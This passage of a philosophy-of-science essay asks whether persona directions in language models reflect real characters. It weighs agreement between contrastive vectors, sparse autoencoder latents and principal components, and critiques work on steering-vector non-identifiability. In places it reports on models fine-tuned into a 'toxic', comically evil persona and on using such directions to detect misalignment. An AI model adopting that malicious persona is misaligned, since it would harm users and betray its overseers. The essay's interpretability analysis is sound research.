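The agreement might have been guaranteed from the start, since the theory helped to produce every value. To guard against this, van Fraassen adopts the philosopher Clark Glymour's requirement that the same measurements could have had results that refuted the hypothesis. Under the gas law, for example, pressure times volume divided by temperature is constant. If a gas has pressure 2, volume 3 and temperature 30, and later has pressure 3, volume 1 and temperature 15, the result is 0.2 both times. Had the second temperature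 been 11, the second result would have been 0.27 and the law would have failed. Comparisons of persona directions can also meet this requirement, because two methods applied to the same model could produce directions with a cosine near zero.

The dispute about atoms is only partly like the one about personas, however. Nobody in Perrin's time could see a molecule, but a researcher can print every entry of a persona direction. In one sense, every direction in activation space exists, including random ones, so the disagreement is about whether a particular direction has any special standing in the model. Eronen concedes that a committed anti-realist could accept robustness as a reason to use a theory without believing in the things it describes. Someone could likewise use persona directions to monitor a model while remaining neutral about whether it contains any characters.

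### How much agreement is worth

Bayes' theorem shows how much agreement between methods should raise a doubtful researcher's confidence that a persona feature is real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the researcher thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a model has a real feature corresponding to some persona. Each method reports a particular direction with probability 0.9 if the feature is real and 0.3 if it is not.

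If the methods err independently, the probability of three reports is 0.9³ = 0.729 when the feature is real and 0.3³ = 0.027 when it is not. Combining these with the starting probabilities gives:

P(real, given three reports) = (0.2 × 0.729) / (0.2 × 0.729 + 0.8 × 0.027) = 0.1458 / 0.1674 ≈ 0.87

Now suppose that all three methods share one source of error, such as a badly written list of traits. If one of them reports the direction, they all do, so three reports carry no more information than one:

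P(real, given three reports) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

| Number of reports | Probability if errors are independent | Probability if all errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.43 |

The researcher ends up fairly confident that the feature is real in the independent case, but in the shared case it is still more likely to be an artifact. The three methods agree equally well in both cases, so the researcher needs separate evidence that they are independent.

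Wimsatt's formula gives the probability of three independent false reports when there is nothing to find, which is 0.027 here. This is easily misread as the probability that there is nothing to find given three reports, which is 0.13 in this calculation. The second probability also depends on the starting probability that there is something to find. Three independent reports would raise a starting probability of 0.05 to only 0.59, but would raise one of 0.5 to 0.96. Reconstructions of Perrin's reasoning face the same issue. Van Fraassen notes that the philosopher Peter Achinstein had to include a minimum starting probability that atoms exist among his premises.

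A "report" in this calculation must mean that a method found this particular direction, not just any direction. Principal component analysis always produces a first component, and subtracting two averages almost always leaves a difference. Finding some direction is therefore equally likely whether or not the feature is real, so any number of such results would leave the probability at 0.2.

Agreement on a particular direction can be much stronger evidence than the example suggests, because methods that err independently are unlikely to err in the same direction. Suppose that the second and third methods, when they err, each have only a one-in-ten chance of landing on the first method's wrong direction. The probability of a matching false report from each of them falls from 0.3 to 0.03, and three matching reports raise the probability that the feature is real to more than 0.99. Random errors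 in a space with thousands of dimensions would match even less often than one time in ten. But a shared source of error would push all three methods toward the same wrong direction, and the probability that the feature is real would still be 0.43. Agreement can therefore practically rule out random error, but it doesn't show whether the methods found a real persona feature or made the same mistake.

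A single reliable method can also produce a high probability. Eronen discusses the philosopher Robert Hudson's argument that, in many supposed cases of robustness, the important step was finding one sufficiently reliable process. The arithmetic supports him up to a point. A single method that gave false reports only 3 percent of the time would raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.88, slightly more than three independent methods with a 30 percent rate would. Agreement matters for persona directions because researchers have no method they know to be this reliable.

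### From atoms to personas

Applying Salmon's reading to personas requires a candidate for the common cause, and Wang and colleagues propose one. They suggest that a model acquires a variety of personas during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies one of them. If so, the three methods find the same character in different ways. An instruction to be evil brings the character out, fine-tuning on bad advice makes its latent more active, and a cast of roles varies along its direction because some roles resemble it more than others.

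If the characters form early and later training mostly changes how active they are, that would explain why Wang and colleagues could detect misaligned models with a dictionary trained on the base model. It would also explain why Moskvoretskii and colleagues could steer a finished chat model with directions from early pretraining.

Lu and colleagues analyzed roles and traits separately, and in both analyses the first component had an assistant-like end. This evidence is closer to what Wimsatt had in mind, because a peculiarity in the list of roles, such as too many monsters, could not have produced the result for traits.

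But the two analyses are not fully independent, because both used principal components on the same models and relied on instructions written by a language model. Suppose that when the analysis of roles is misleading, the analysis of traits has a 0.6 probability of being misleading in the same way, instead of 0.3. With the other numbers unchanged, the two results raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.53, compared with 0.69 if they were independent and 0.43 if they shared every error. The second analysis therefore adds some evidence, but it raises the probability less than half as much as an independent one would.

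These results also lack an equivalent of the lettered grid. The toxic persona latent comes from GPT-4o and the Assistant Axis from three open models, so nobody can compare their directions directly. The argument would be as strong as the one about platelets only if researchers applied all three methods to the same character in the same layer of the same model and found high cosines between the resulting directions.

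If the argument succeeds, it shows that a persona direction is real in the sense that it doesn't depend on the method used to find it, but not that the model uses the direction. Hacking stresses that people could see that the dense bodies belonged to the cell without knowing what they were. Biochemistry was needed to find out what they did, just as steering and ablation are needed to find out what a persona direction does.

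The argument also does not show that the direction is specific to a character. Salmon's reasoning leads to a common cause, but that cause could be a tone of voice, such as bluntness, that malicious characters happen to share.

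## The case that agreement comes from shared method

The realist argument relies on multiplying small chances of error, which is valid only if the methods go wrong independently. If they share their errors, the researcher's probability in the earlier calculation stays at 0.43 however many methods agree. Philosophers have long suspected that different methods share more than they seem to. This is fairly easy to check for persona directions, because researchers publish their prompts and procedures, and because part of the overlap follows from mathematics alone.

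### Illusory robustness

Wimsatt himself warned about this danger, which he called illusory robustness, in the 1981 essay that Soler and colleagues reprint. His main example is group selection, the idea that evolution can favor a trait because it helps a whole group to survive or multiply. Biologists had built mathematical models of group selection, and almost all of them predicted that it would matter only under rare conditions. The biologist Michael Wade then tested it on laboratory populations of flour beetles and found that, over a wide range of conditions, it was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection working in the opposite direction.

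Wade reexamined twelve of the models and found five recurring simplifying assumptions. Every model made at least three, and five models made all five. The assumptions were biologically wrong, and each one alone weakened group selection in the models. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups, although differences in reproduction usually affect selection much more than differences in lifespan. Some of the modelers were sympathetic to group selection and others were skeptical, so a common agenda doesn't explain the pattern. Wimsatt blames a habit of thinking of groups as mere collections of individuals, which made the assumptions look harmless.

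He concludes more generally that shortcuts in reasoning cause systematic errors, so two people who take the same shortcut tend to err in the same direction, and several shortcuts used together can hide one another's biases. A thirteenth model of the same kind would probably have agreed with the other twelve.

The philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober made a related criticism in 1993, arguing that if all the models are wrong, they may agree on something false. They were responding to the biologist Richard Levins, who had written that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Levins meant that if several unrealistic models give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on what is unrealistic in any one of them. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) illustrates the problem with a model of segregation in which simulated residents move around a checkerboard,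 looking for neighbors from their own group. Even if a result holds however far the residents can see, a researcher can use it to draw conclusions about real cities only if there is reason to think that one of those distances is correct.

In Weisberg's answer, as Houkes and colleagues describe it, a researcher who finds that several models share a result then looks for the smallest set of common features that is enough to produce it. The researcher can conclude that any system with these features will show the result, and can then check whether the real system has them. For persona directions, the equivalent step is to find which common features of the methods are enough to make them agree, and whether those features belong to the model or to the procedure.

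### What makes two methods different

Methods that look different can still make the same mistakes. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, therefore define independence in terms of errors. Two methods are independent if, once we know whether the phenomenon is real, learning that one method got it right gives us no information about whether the other did. This condition lets us multiply their probabilities of error. It holds when the methods rely on different causal processes and have different biases, and it can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

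Whether two methods are independent also depends on the question. Functional MRI tracks oxygen in the blood, while magnetoencephalography tracks the tiny currents that neurons produce when they communicate. This makes them fairly independent ways of finding out which area of the brain is active, but not of finding out which mental function is at work, because for that both rely on the same hypotheses about which area does what.

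A contrastive direction and a latent may be fairly independent evidence that activations shift in a certain way when a model becomes malicious, but they are much less independent as evidence that the shift belongs to a character. Both methods rely on people or language models to decide what counts as the character by reading text.

Kuorikoski and Marchionni also argue that an error shared by all the methods would explain agreement just as well as a true result would, so they reject the popular reading of Perrin's result, on which agreement would be a miracle if the result were false. But they don't think critics can dismiss a result merely by pointing out that triangulation sometimes fails. Scientists discover shared errors case by case, by replicating experiments and calibrating instruments, and should lower their confidence only as far as they have reason to suspect such an error. A serious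 critic of persona directions therefore has to identify which errors the methods share.

In 2018, the philosopher Jonah Schupbach proposed a test for whether a further method is different in the way that matters. As Harris (2025) explains it in *Robustness Reexamined*, the method must be able to rule out a rival explanation that the earlier results did not. When the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jittering in water in 1827, one possible explanation was a sexual drive in the pollen. Watching more pollen would not have helped to exclude this explanation, but watching inorganic grains did, because molecular collisions should make them jitter too and a sexual drive in pollen should not.

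Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a contrastive direction for "evil" has three possible explanations: a malicious character (probability 0.2), the wording of the instructions (0.4) and a harsh tone (0.4). A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text then finds the same direction. The probability of this agreement is 0.9 if the direction represents the character or the tone, and 0.1 if it represents the wording. Updating gives 0.31 for the character, 0.07 for the wording and 0.62 for the tone. The wording is now an unlikely explanation, but the tone is still twice as probable as the character. If agreement from further methods is equally likely under both of these explanations, that ratio will stay the same, and the probability of the character can't rise above one in three.

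Harris accepts Schupbach's test for cases like the pollen but has doubts about extending it to models. If two models of an epidemic both predict that an intervention will eradicate a disease, the fact that it would do so can explain the predictions only together with the claim that both models are adequate for telling whether the intervention works. Similarly, a person's weight explains the reading on a scale only if the scale is working. Harris argues that the test doesn't apply at all when the models make incompatible assumptions about the thing they describe.

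Sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis both start from activations, which are measurements of an actual network. But a sparse autoencoder describes activations as sums of a few directions that can lie at any angle to one another, whereas principal component analysis describes them with perpendicular axes. These descriptions conflict if researchers treat both as accounts of how the network stores characters. In that case, a persona can explain the agreement only if both methods can detect personas. Showing that they can requires separate evidence, such as tests on a network in which researchers have planted a direction themselves.

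### What the persona methods share

The table below lists the main choices in the usual contrastive pipeline, in Wang et al., and in Lu et al.

| Choice | Contrastive direction | Sparse autoencoder with model diffing | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the activations | One layer of one model | The middle layer of GPT-4o | The middle layer of each of three open models |
| Tokens in the average | The response | Everything except the system message | The response |
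| Writer of the materials | A language model writes the instructions and questions | GPT-4o writes the good and bad advice | Claude Sonnet 4 helps to list the roles and writes the instructions |
| Judge | A language model scores the trait | GPT-4o grades the misalignment | GPT-4.1 mini sorts the role-play |
| Form of the answer | One arrow | A list of arrows | Perpendicular arrows |

Researchers can compare two directions only within one layer of one model, so any peculiarity of that layer affects both. For example, if one entry of the activations varied a hundred times as much as the others, it could dominate both the difference between two averages and the principal components. Lu and colleagues partly guard against this by comparing their axis with PC1 at every layer. But the residual stream is a running sum, so a peculiarity in one layer can carry over into the next.

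All three methods also look for directions, and a character need not be represented as one. Suppose a character is present when an activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and absent when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The average activation is (0, 0) in both cases, so there is no contrastive direction. The four points also vary equally in every direction, so no principal component explains more of the variance than another. Both methods would miss the character, and their results would agree. A sparse autoencoder might do better because it could learn one latent for (1, 1) and another for (−1, −1), although neither would represent the whole character.

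Averaging over tokens favors whatever persists through a passage. A latent that scores 2 on each of 100 tokens averages 2, while one that scores 20 on five of those tokens and zero on the rest averages 1. Characters persist through a passage, but so do tone, format and subject matter. Wang and colleagues observe that many of their ten latents seem to encode properties shared across long stretches of a document, and that the tokens on which a latent is active often have no obvious connection with its meaning.

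The methods do average over different kinds of text, though. The contrastive method and the principal components use responses that the model has written in character, so the text differs from one persona to another. Model diffing, as Wang and colleagues describe it, runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same examples, so a rise in a latent's activation comes from a change in how the model processes the text. This makes model diffing less vulnerable to the objection that a direction only tracks how characters write.

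Lu and colleagues took the responses that the post-trained Gemma model had written in its roles and passed them through Gemma's base model, which had no post-training. The two models' principal components were nearly identical. Lu and colleagues suggest that the axes existed before post-training, and they may well be right. But both models processed the same words, so we would also expect this result if the components mostly describe differences between the texts.

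The language models that write and judge the materials are another shared source of error. The judge sorted the role-play largely by whether the model still identified itself as an AI system. The default assistant, with which the role-play was contrasted, answered under system prompts such as "You are a large language model". Part of the Assistant Axis could therefore track whether the model talks about being an AI. The same judge sorted the vectors used to compute the principal components, so PC1 could have the same flaw.

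Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the bad advice, fine-tuned it on that advice, and used it to grade the results. They describe the obviously incorrect advice as often cartoonish, and steering with latent #10 produces a comically evil character. If language models share a stereotype of wickedness, methods that use them to write or recognize wickedness will tend to find that stereotype. Latent #10 was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, which is some evidence for this worry, although those models also gave less clearly malicious answers.

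Tone is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out for the Assistant Axis. When Lu and colleagues told Llama that it was a planner and asked its name, it answered "Ethan Thompson". When they also steered it away from the assistant, it called itself "Ka'zion" and wrote about the whispers of the cosmos. Strong steering often produced this mystical, theatrical style, whatever the role. Steering along an axis from plain to theatrical prose would have the same effect, and such an axis would also put bards and ghosts at one end of PC1 and reviewers and consultants at the other.

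### Two links in the algebra

Some of the agreement would appear whatever the network had learned. Consider how model diffing ranks latents. Since a rebuilt activation is an offset plus a sum of scores times decoder vectors, averaging over tokens averages the scores, and subtracting the average before fine-tuning from the average after it cancels the offset:

m̂₊ − m̂₋ = Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + … + Δₙdₙ

Here m̂₊ and m̂₋ are the average reconstructed activations after and before fine-tuning, and Δᵢ is the rise in the average score of latent i. Apart from the autoencoder's reconstruction error, the left side is a contrastive direction between the two models. The rises are the coordinates of this direction along the decoder vectors, so ranking latents by their rise amounts to ranking the coordinates of a difference of means.

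For example, suppose the latent with decoder vector (0.6, 0.8) rises by 5, the latent with decoder vector (1, 0) rises by 1, and nothing else changes. The difference of means is (3, 4) + (1, 0) = (4, 4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the top-ranked latent, (0.6, 0.8). Reporting that the two methods agree would add no information beyond the first calculation.

In a large dictionary, a single latent is less closely tied to the contrast. The formula guarantees that the latents' rises add up to the contrast, but any one latent may point in a very different direction. If 100 perpendicular latents all rise by the same amount, for example, each has a cosine of only 0.1 with the total. The contrast is also between two models, whereas the usual pipeline compares one model under two instructions. The algebra doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning on bad advice moves activations in the same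 direction as an instruction to be evil, so if the two movements coincide, that is a finding about the network.

Principal components have their own link to contrastive directions. Take two groups of equal size whose means differ by δ, and let S be the average of the covariance matrices within each group. A covariance matrix records how much a set of points varies along every direction, so that the variance along a direction u of length one is uᵀSu. The overall mean is halfway between the groups, which puts each group's own mean at a distance of δ/2 from it. Pooling the groups gives the covariance matrix

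C = S + δδᵀ/4

and the variance along u becomes uᵀSu + (u · δ)²/4. The second term is greatest when u points along δ. If the groups are 10 units apart, it adds a variance of 25 in that direction and nothing at right angles to it. If the variance within the groups is no more than 1 in any direction, PC1 has to follow the contrast almost exactly.

The formula may still apply to Lu and colleagues' analysis, even though they didn't include the default assistant among their vectors. They pooled vectors from full and partial role-play, and a model that is only partly playing a role is still partly the assistant. The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows what effect this pooling could have.

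Suppose the default assistant is 4 units from the average fully played character, and the characters differ only at right angles to the line between that average and the assistant, with a variance of 1. Each partial role-play vector lies halfway between its character and the assistant. The average partial vector is therefore on that line, 2 units from the assistant. The partial vectors are half as spread out as the characters, so their variance is 0.25.

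Pooling equal numbers of full and partial vectors gives a variance of 2²/4 = 1 along the line and (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625 at right angles. These are the variances along the principal components, and the larger one belongs to the line, so PC1 has a cosine of 1 with the contrastive axis even though every fully played character is equally far along the line. They match only because half the vectors come from answers in which the model was still partly the assistant.

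Either of two small changes would put PC1 at right angles to the contrast, making the cosine 0. Removing the partial vectors would leave no variance along the line. Keeping them but placing the assistant 3 units away instead of 4 would reduce that variance to 1.5²/4 = 0.5625, below 0.625.

The actual data certainly mixed the two kinds of vectors, because every model had more vectors than the 275 roles. At least 173 roles in Gemma, 188 in Qwen and 102 in Llama contributed both. It is unclear whether the mixture produced PC1, because real characters may also differ in how much they resemble the assistant. Running the analysis on the fully played characters alone would help settle this.

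If assistant-like and other responses are far apart, the contrast and PC1 agree. Weisberg's extra step is meant to find conditionals of this kind. The distance between the two groups is a fact about the model and its responses, so the agreement gives some information about them. But both calculations measure the same gap, so a researcher who treats them as two pieces of evidence counts that gap twice.

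### How a realist can reply

Realists can point out that Wang and colleagues trained the dictionary on ordinary documents, without role-play or labels for characters, so a badly worded instruction or a biased judge could not have put the toxic persona latent there. But the selection of the latent was not independent, because the researchers chose it from 2.1 million candidates using a difference of means and then a language model's grades.

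The choice of test prompts doesn't seem to explain the result either, since the four main latents stayed in the top 100 when Wang and colleagues ranked latents on the fine-tuning data alone. But that variant still uses averaging and subtraction, and it covers only the ranking. They say they don't know how well an unsupervised approach would identify which latents cause the misbehavior.

The steering results are harder to attribute to shared method, because steering tests how adding a vector to a model's activations changes what it writes, rather than comparing averages. A language model graded the responses, but the researchers also read samples of high-scoring answers from each model they called misaligned and confirmed that most were correctly graded. Steering can't show whether the latent represents a character or a tone, but it does show that the latent is more than a by-product of the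 ranking.

The data used to compute PC1 included assistant-like behavior, though not the default assistant itself. This weakens the best-known reply for principal components, which is that PC1 came from the roles alone and the default assistant still lies at one end of it. The cast included a role called "assistant", which is among the five most extreme roles on Gemma's third component, and the partial role-play vectors came from responses in which the model still identified itself as an AI system.

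The analysis of traits is a better reply. In that analysis, the judge scored each trait from 0 to 100 instead of sorting responses into full and partial role-play, so there is no obvious way for the effect in the toy case to arise. PC1 still had an assistant-like end. However, language models also wrote these texts, which could have differed in tone.

These replies are much more convincing for some comparisons than for others. The Assistant Axis and PC1 share a model, a layer, a cast, a judge and nearly all of their text, so a high cosine between them is weak evidence of anything beyond a large gap in the data. A latent from a dictionary trained on ordinary documents shares far less with a contrastive direction, so a high cosine between those two would be harder to dismiss.

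### Comparing the results with a baseline

Because the methods share so much, researchers need to know how much agreement to expect when there is no persona to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of the fish's brain that seemed to respond to the pictures, because it made a great many comparisons without correcting for their number. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a hundred tests where no effect exists will produce about five false positives on average.

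*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the insides of language models has the same problem. In one demonstration, BERT, an older language model, processed 300 sentences from film reviews with all its weights set at random. Some principal components of its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier could partly tell positive reviews from negative ones. Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations. Effects that are well above chance but no larger than a random network would give are more troublesome. Sparse autoencoders have the problem too, since other researchers have found seemingly interpretable latents in randomly initialized networks.

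The proposed remedy is to rerun the whole analysis on a system that lacks the mechanism in question. Researchers can randomize all of a network's weights, reset only some layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version. A small number of runs can be enough. If the real result beats all of 20 random versions, the probability of doing so by luck is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

For persona directions, researchers could pass the trained model's role-play responses through a network of the same design with random weights, then compute the contrast and PC1 from its activations. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so theatrical and businesslike texts would have different average activations. If the cosine between the contrast and PC1 were as high as in the trained model, their agreement would show nothing about what the trained model had learned.

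*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating all the activations as a baseline, but that would be useless for this comparison because it rotates the contrast and PC1 together, leaving the cosine between them unchanged. It would be a better test for a sparse autoencoder, because a dictionary trained on the original activations should no longer fit the rotated ones.

Another baseline takes less compute because it needs no new network. A researcher can replace the default assistant with a randomly chosen role vector, minus the average role vector. On average, the share of this vector's squared length that lies along PC1 is roughly the share of the variance that PC1 explains. In Gemma, four components explain 70 percent of the variance, so PC1 explains at least 17.5 percent, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.42. The same reasoning gives at least 0.30 for Qwen,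 which needs eight components, and 0.19 for Llama, which needs 19. The default assistant's cosine is above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models. That is higher than these minimums, but the difference is far less striking than it would be against random directions, whose cosines would be close to zero.

Schuster and Boge point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) that several methods may give the same wrong explanation of a network, and that researchers usually have no known answer to compare it with. They therefore require each method to give consistent results on its own, when applied in relevantly similar ways, before anyone compares it with others. For persona directions, this would mean rewording the instructions, retraining the dictionary from a different random start and changing the cast of roles. If a method's direction changes a lot under these variations, a single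 agreement with another method may be luck.

Even a method that passes all these tests may not identify a unique direction. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, and comparing the network with random ones can't show which explanation is right.

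## The case that a persona direction is a tool and many would serve

If several incompatible explanations fit the same network, researchers may not need to choose between them. Instrumentalists judge a scientific idea by how well it helps people predict and control things, whether or not it describes what is really there. On this view, a persona direction is good if it predicts when a model will act like a villain or helps prevent it. If another direction works equally well, researchers can use either.

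### Judging a direction by its effects

People who build steering software already treat persona directions as tools. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) developed EasySteer, a program with ready-made steering vectors for eight purposes, including safety, personality and writing style. In one demonstration, they asked a model whether it would want to become President of the United States. Without steering, it answered that it was just an AI and had no personal ambitions. With a personality vector added, it said it wanted the job and had the leadership skills for it. Another vector made a model name Paris as the capital of the UK. The researchers measured how fast the software ran and how well the steering worked, and neither measure depends on whether the model contains an ambitious character.

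A direction can also steer a model well when the activations along it don't follow a simple pattern. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) found a direction that made five open models call external tools, such as a program that runs code, less often. On math problems, adding it to Mistral-7B cut the average number of tool calls from 3.90 to 0.56, and ablating it raised the average to 4.82. Yet activations at the moments when a model calls a tool were widely scattered and formed two clusters, rather than all lying toward one end of the direction, as we would expect if it were a simple switch. An instrumentalist can use the direction without explaining this pattern, which is a puzzle for a realist.

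Van Fraassen, who doubted that Perrin had proved the existence of molecules, defended a careful version of this attitude called constructive empiricism, which holds that science aims only to get observable events right. *Position*, a paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) on what interpretability research can claim, applies the idea to sparse autoencoders. A researcher can use their latents to predict and control a model without claiming that the latents are the model's real concepts.

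### Patterns that many directions can capture

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett takes a position between realism and instrumentalism, comparing beliefs to centers of gravity. A center of gravity is a mathematical point, not a physical part of an object, but physicists take it seriously because it helps them describe real forces. Dennett contrasts this with his "lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. A persona direction also has to be useful, since being well defined is not enough.

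Dennett counts a pattern as real if it makes a shorter description possible, whether or not anyone has found that description. He imagines a picture of ten rows of ninety dots, with ten black dots followed by ten white ones, and so on. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are the wrong color, someone can instead send the rule and the positions of those nine dots, which take 10 bits each, or 90 bits in total. For pure noise, no description is shorter than the full list.

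The same test works for a persona direction. Suppose that half of a million responses are villainous and a researcher wants to record which ones. Listing them one by one takes a million bits. Someone who already has the activations could instead use a direction that classifies 95 percent of the responses correctly, and correct its mistakes in about 286,000 bits. Storing the direction takes about 66,000 more, at 16 bits for each of its 4,096 entries. The total is about 352,000 bits, far fewer than the list takes, so the direction captures a real pattern in Dennett's sense, but many other directions would too.

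Dennett accepts this consequence. He describes two people, Jones and Brown, who interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. Their interpretations agree in general but sometimes lead to different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. Each is usually right and attributes the failures to noise. Dennett thinks such disagreements can be real, whereas the philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which express the same temperature in different units. If neither person can improve by studying the cases where the other does better, Dennett thinks both patterns are equally real and no deeper fact determines which one describes Ella's true beliefs.

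Two persona directions could be related in the same way. Suppose each predicts with 90 percent accuracy whether a model's next answer will be harmful. If their errors are independent, they disagree about 180 answers in every 1,000, and each is right about 90 of those. A realist will ask which one tracks the malicious character, but on Dennett's view that question may have no answer. Researchers should first check whether combining the two projections gives better predictions than either one alone, which would mean that neither direction captures the whole pattern.

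*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) applies Dennett's idea to the characters themselves. On this account, a character has mental states if attributing them is an efficient way to predict its behavior. The patterns in its behavior emerge from the exchange between user and model and are recorded in the conversation, so the same character could continue even if several models took turns producing it. A persona direction belongs to one layer of one model, so a persona could be real in Dennett's sense without having a direction.

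This flexibility can make it too easy to find patterns. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) defends a similar view of grammar, on which linguistic structure can be real in a network even if no circuit matches it, but warns that an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, in which a short program must be able to translate a physical system's state into the pattern. Persona directions should do fairly well on this test, because projecting an activation onto a direction takes only multiplication and addition. A large network trained to read characters from activations might fail it.

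### Why behavior may not single out one direction

Dennett's argument allows for several equally good directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue mathematically that infinitely many directions always steer a model equally well. They call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from longer or shorter copies of it, gives the same outputs for every prompt and steering strength.

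Before a model chooses its next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Let o(h) be the list of logits that follows from activation h. When the steering strength α is small, steering with v changes the logits approximately like this:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian, a matrix with a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every entry of the activation. Each number in it is the rate at which one logit changes as one entry of the activation changes. Jv is therefore the change in each logit per unit of steering strength.

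The null space of J consists of the vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Moving the activation along one of these vectors leaves every logit unchanged, to a first approximation. Adding such a vector to v therefore makes no difference to steering:

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Any multiple of v₀ also works, so a null space with even one direction gives infinitely many vectors that steer exactly as v does.

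For example, suppose activations have three entries, there are two logits, and J copies the first two entries. The vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 12) both change the logits by (3, 4), although their cosine similarity is 25/(5 × 13) = 0.38. The vectors (3, 4, 12) and (3, 4, −12) also have the same effect, even though they point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.70.

The algebra is correct, but it requires an exact null space, which a real model may not have. J has about 50,000 rows and only a few thousand columns, so its shape doesn't guarantee a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely instead on its effective rank, which counts only the directions whose effect exceeds a small fraction of the largest effect, such as 1 percent. But adding enough of a direction with 1 percent of the largest effect would still change the output. If the null space is only approximate,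 the vectors that steer like v form a limited family instead of an infinite one.

Their measurements don't settle the matter because they used a different matrix from the Jacobian. They took activations from 200 prompts and counted the directions in which these varied by more than a small threshold. They found 57 to 63 such directions among the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 116 to 139 among the 2,048 they give for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. These counts describe how activations vary naturally, whereas the Jacobian describes how the output changes when someone alters them. Activations might rarely vary along a direction in which a change would strongly affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't directly verified that the two null spaces coincide. Also, 200 points can vary in at most 199 independent directions. If each prompt supplied one activation,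 as their setup suggests, at least 90 percent of the dimensions in either space would have shown no variation, whatever the model was like.

The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector is invisible in general only if it lies in the null space for every prompt. If the null space for one prompt contains only changes to the third entry of the activation, and the null space for another contains only changes to the second, no direction lies in both. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the model's weights give different prompts largely the same null space, but they did not measure the overlap.

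### What the experiments compared

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on the same two models with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. These traits describe a text more than a character. For each trait, they wrote 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as a request for a professional email about quarterly performance and a request to text a friend about how the quarter went. They calculated a contrastive direction at the middle layer, steered with it, and used automatic classifiers to score the output for the trait.

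They compared steering vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. They treated anything below 0.2 as negligible.

In one test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random perpendicular vector of length one to the contrastive vector v. Over 100 prompts per trait, this made little difference to the scores, with an average d of 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. But the new vector still contained all of v, so the result shows that steering tolerates some noise. It doesn't show that another direction could replace v. They also don't give the length of v. If v were 10 units long, adding one perpendicular unit would turn it by less than 6 degrees.

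They repeated the test with perpendicular vectors as long as v and measured the logits directly. The results of this harder test fit poorly with the null-space argument. In Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector moved the logits between 85 and 105 percent as far as v had. In Llama, the figure was between 54 and 84 percent. So the added vectors clearly changed the output, even if the trait classifiers' scores would hardly change. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that random vectors cause scattered changes that don't push any trait consistently. That may well be true, but it is a different claim from the one they proved. It means that the outputs differ in ways the classifiers don't measure, rather than being the same.

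They emphasize that adding a perpendicular vector to v changed the logits less than replacing v with an unrelated random vector of the same length. The first change was 0.47 to 0.73 times as large as the second. But geometry alone predicts a ratio of about 0.71, even if there is no null space. If all the vectors have length one, adding a perpendicular vector moves v by 1, while replacing v with a random vector, which is nearly perpendicular to it, moves it by about √2, so the expected ratio is 1/√2. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were between 0.47 and 0.68, which geometry alone does not explain.

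The most direct test of agreement between methods compared the contrastive vector with the first principal component of the activations for the same prompts. The table gives the cosine similarity of the two vectors and the difference in their effects.

| Trait | Qwen: cosine | Qwen: Cohen's d | Llama: cosine | Llama: Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.24 | −0.02 | −0.33 | −0.07 |
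| Formality | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Politeness | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Sentiment | 0.21 | 0.01 | −0.54 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | −0.32 | −0.10 | 0.08 | −0.11 |

Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that vectors pointing in very different directions can have equivalent effects. In their most striking case, sentiment in Llama, the cosine between the two vectors is −0.54, but their effects differ by only 0.19 standard deviations.

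The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, though, and reversing this one would make the cosine 0.54, the highest in the table, so these two vectors may be the most closely related pair. If the researchers steered with the component without reversing it, part of it pushed against the contrastive vector, yet the two vectors gave similar scores. Null-space components could explain this, as in the example with (3, 4, 12) and (3, 4, −12). But the scores would also be similar if neither vector changed sentiment much.

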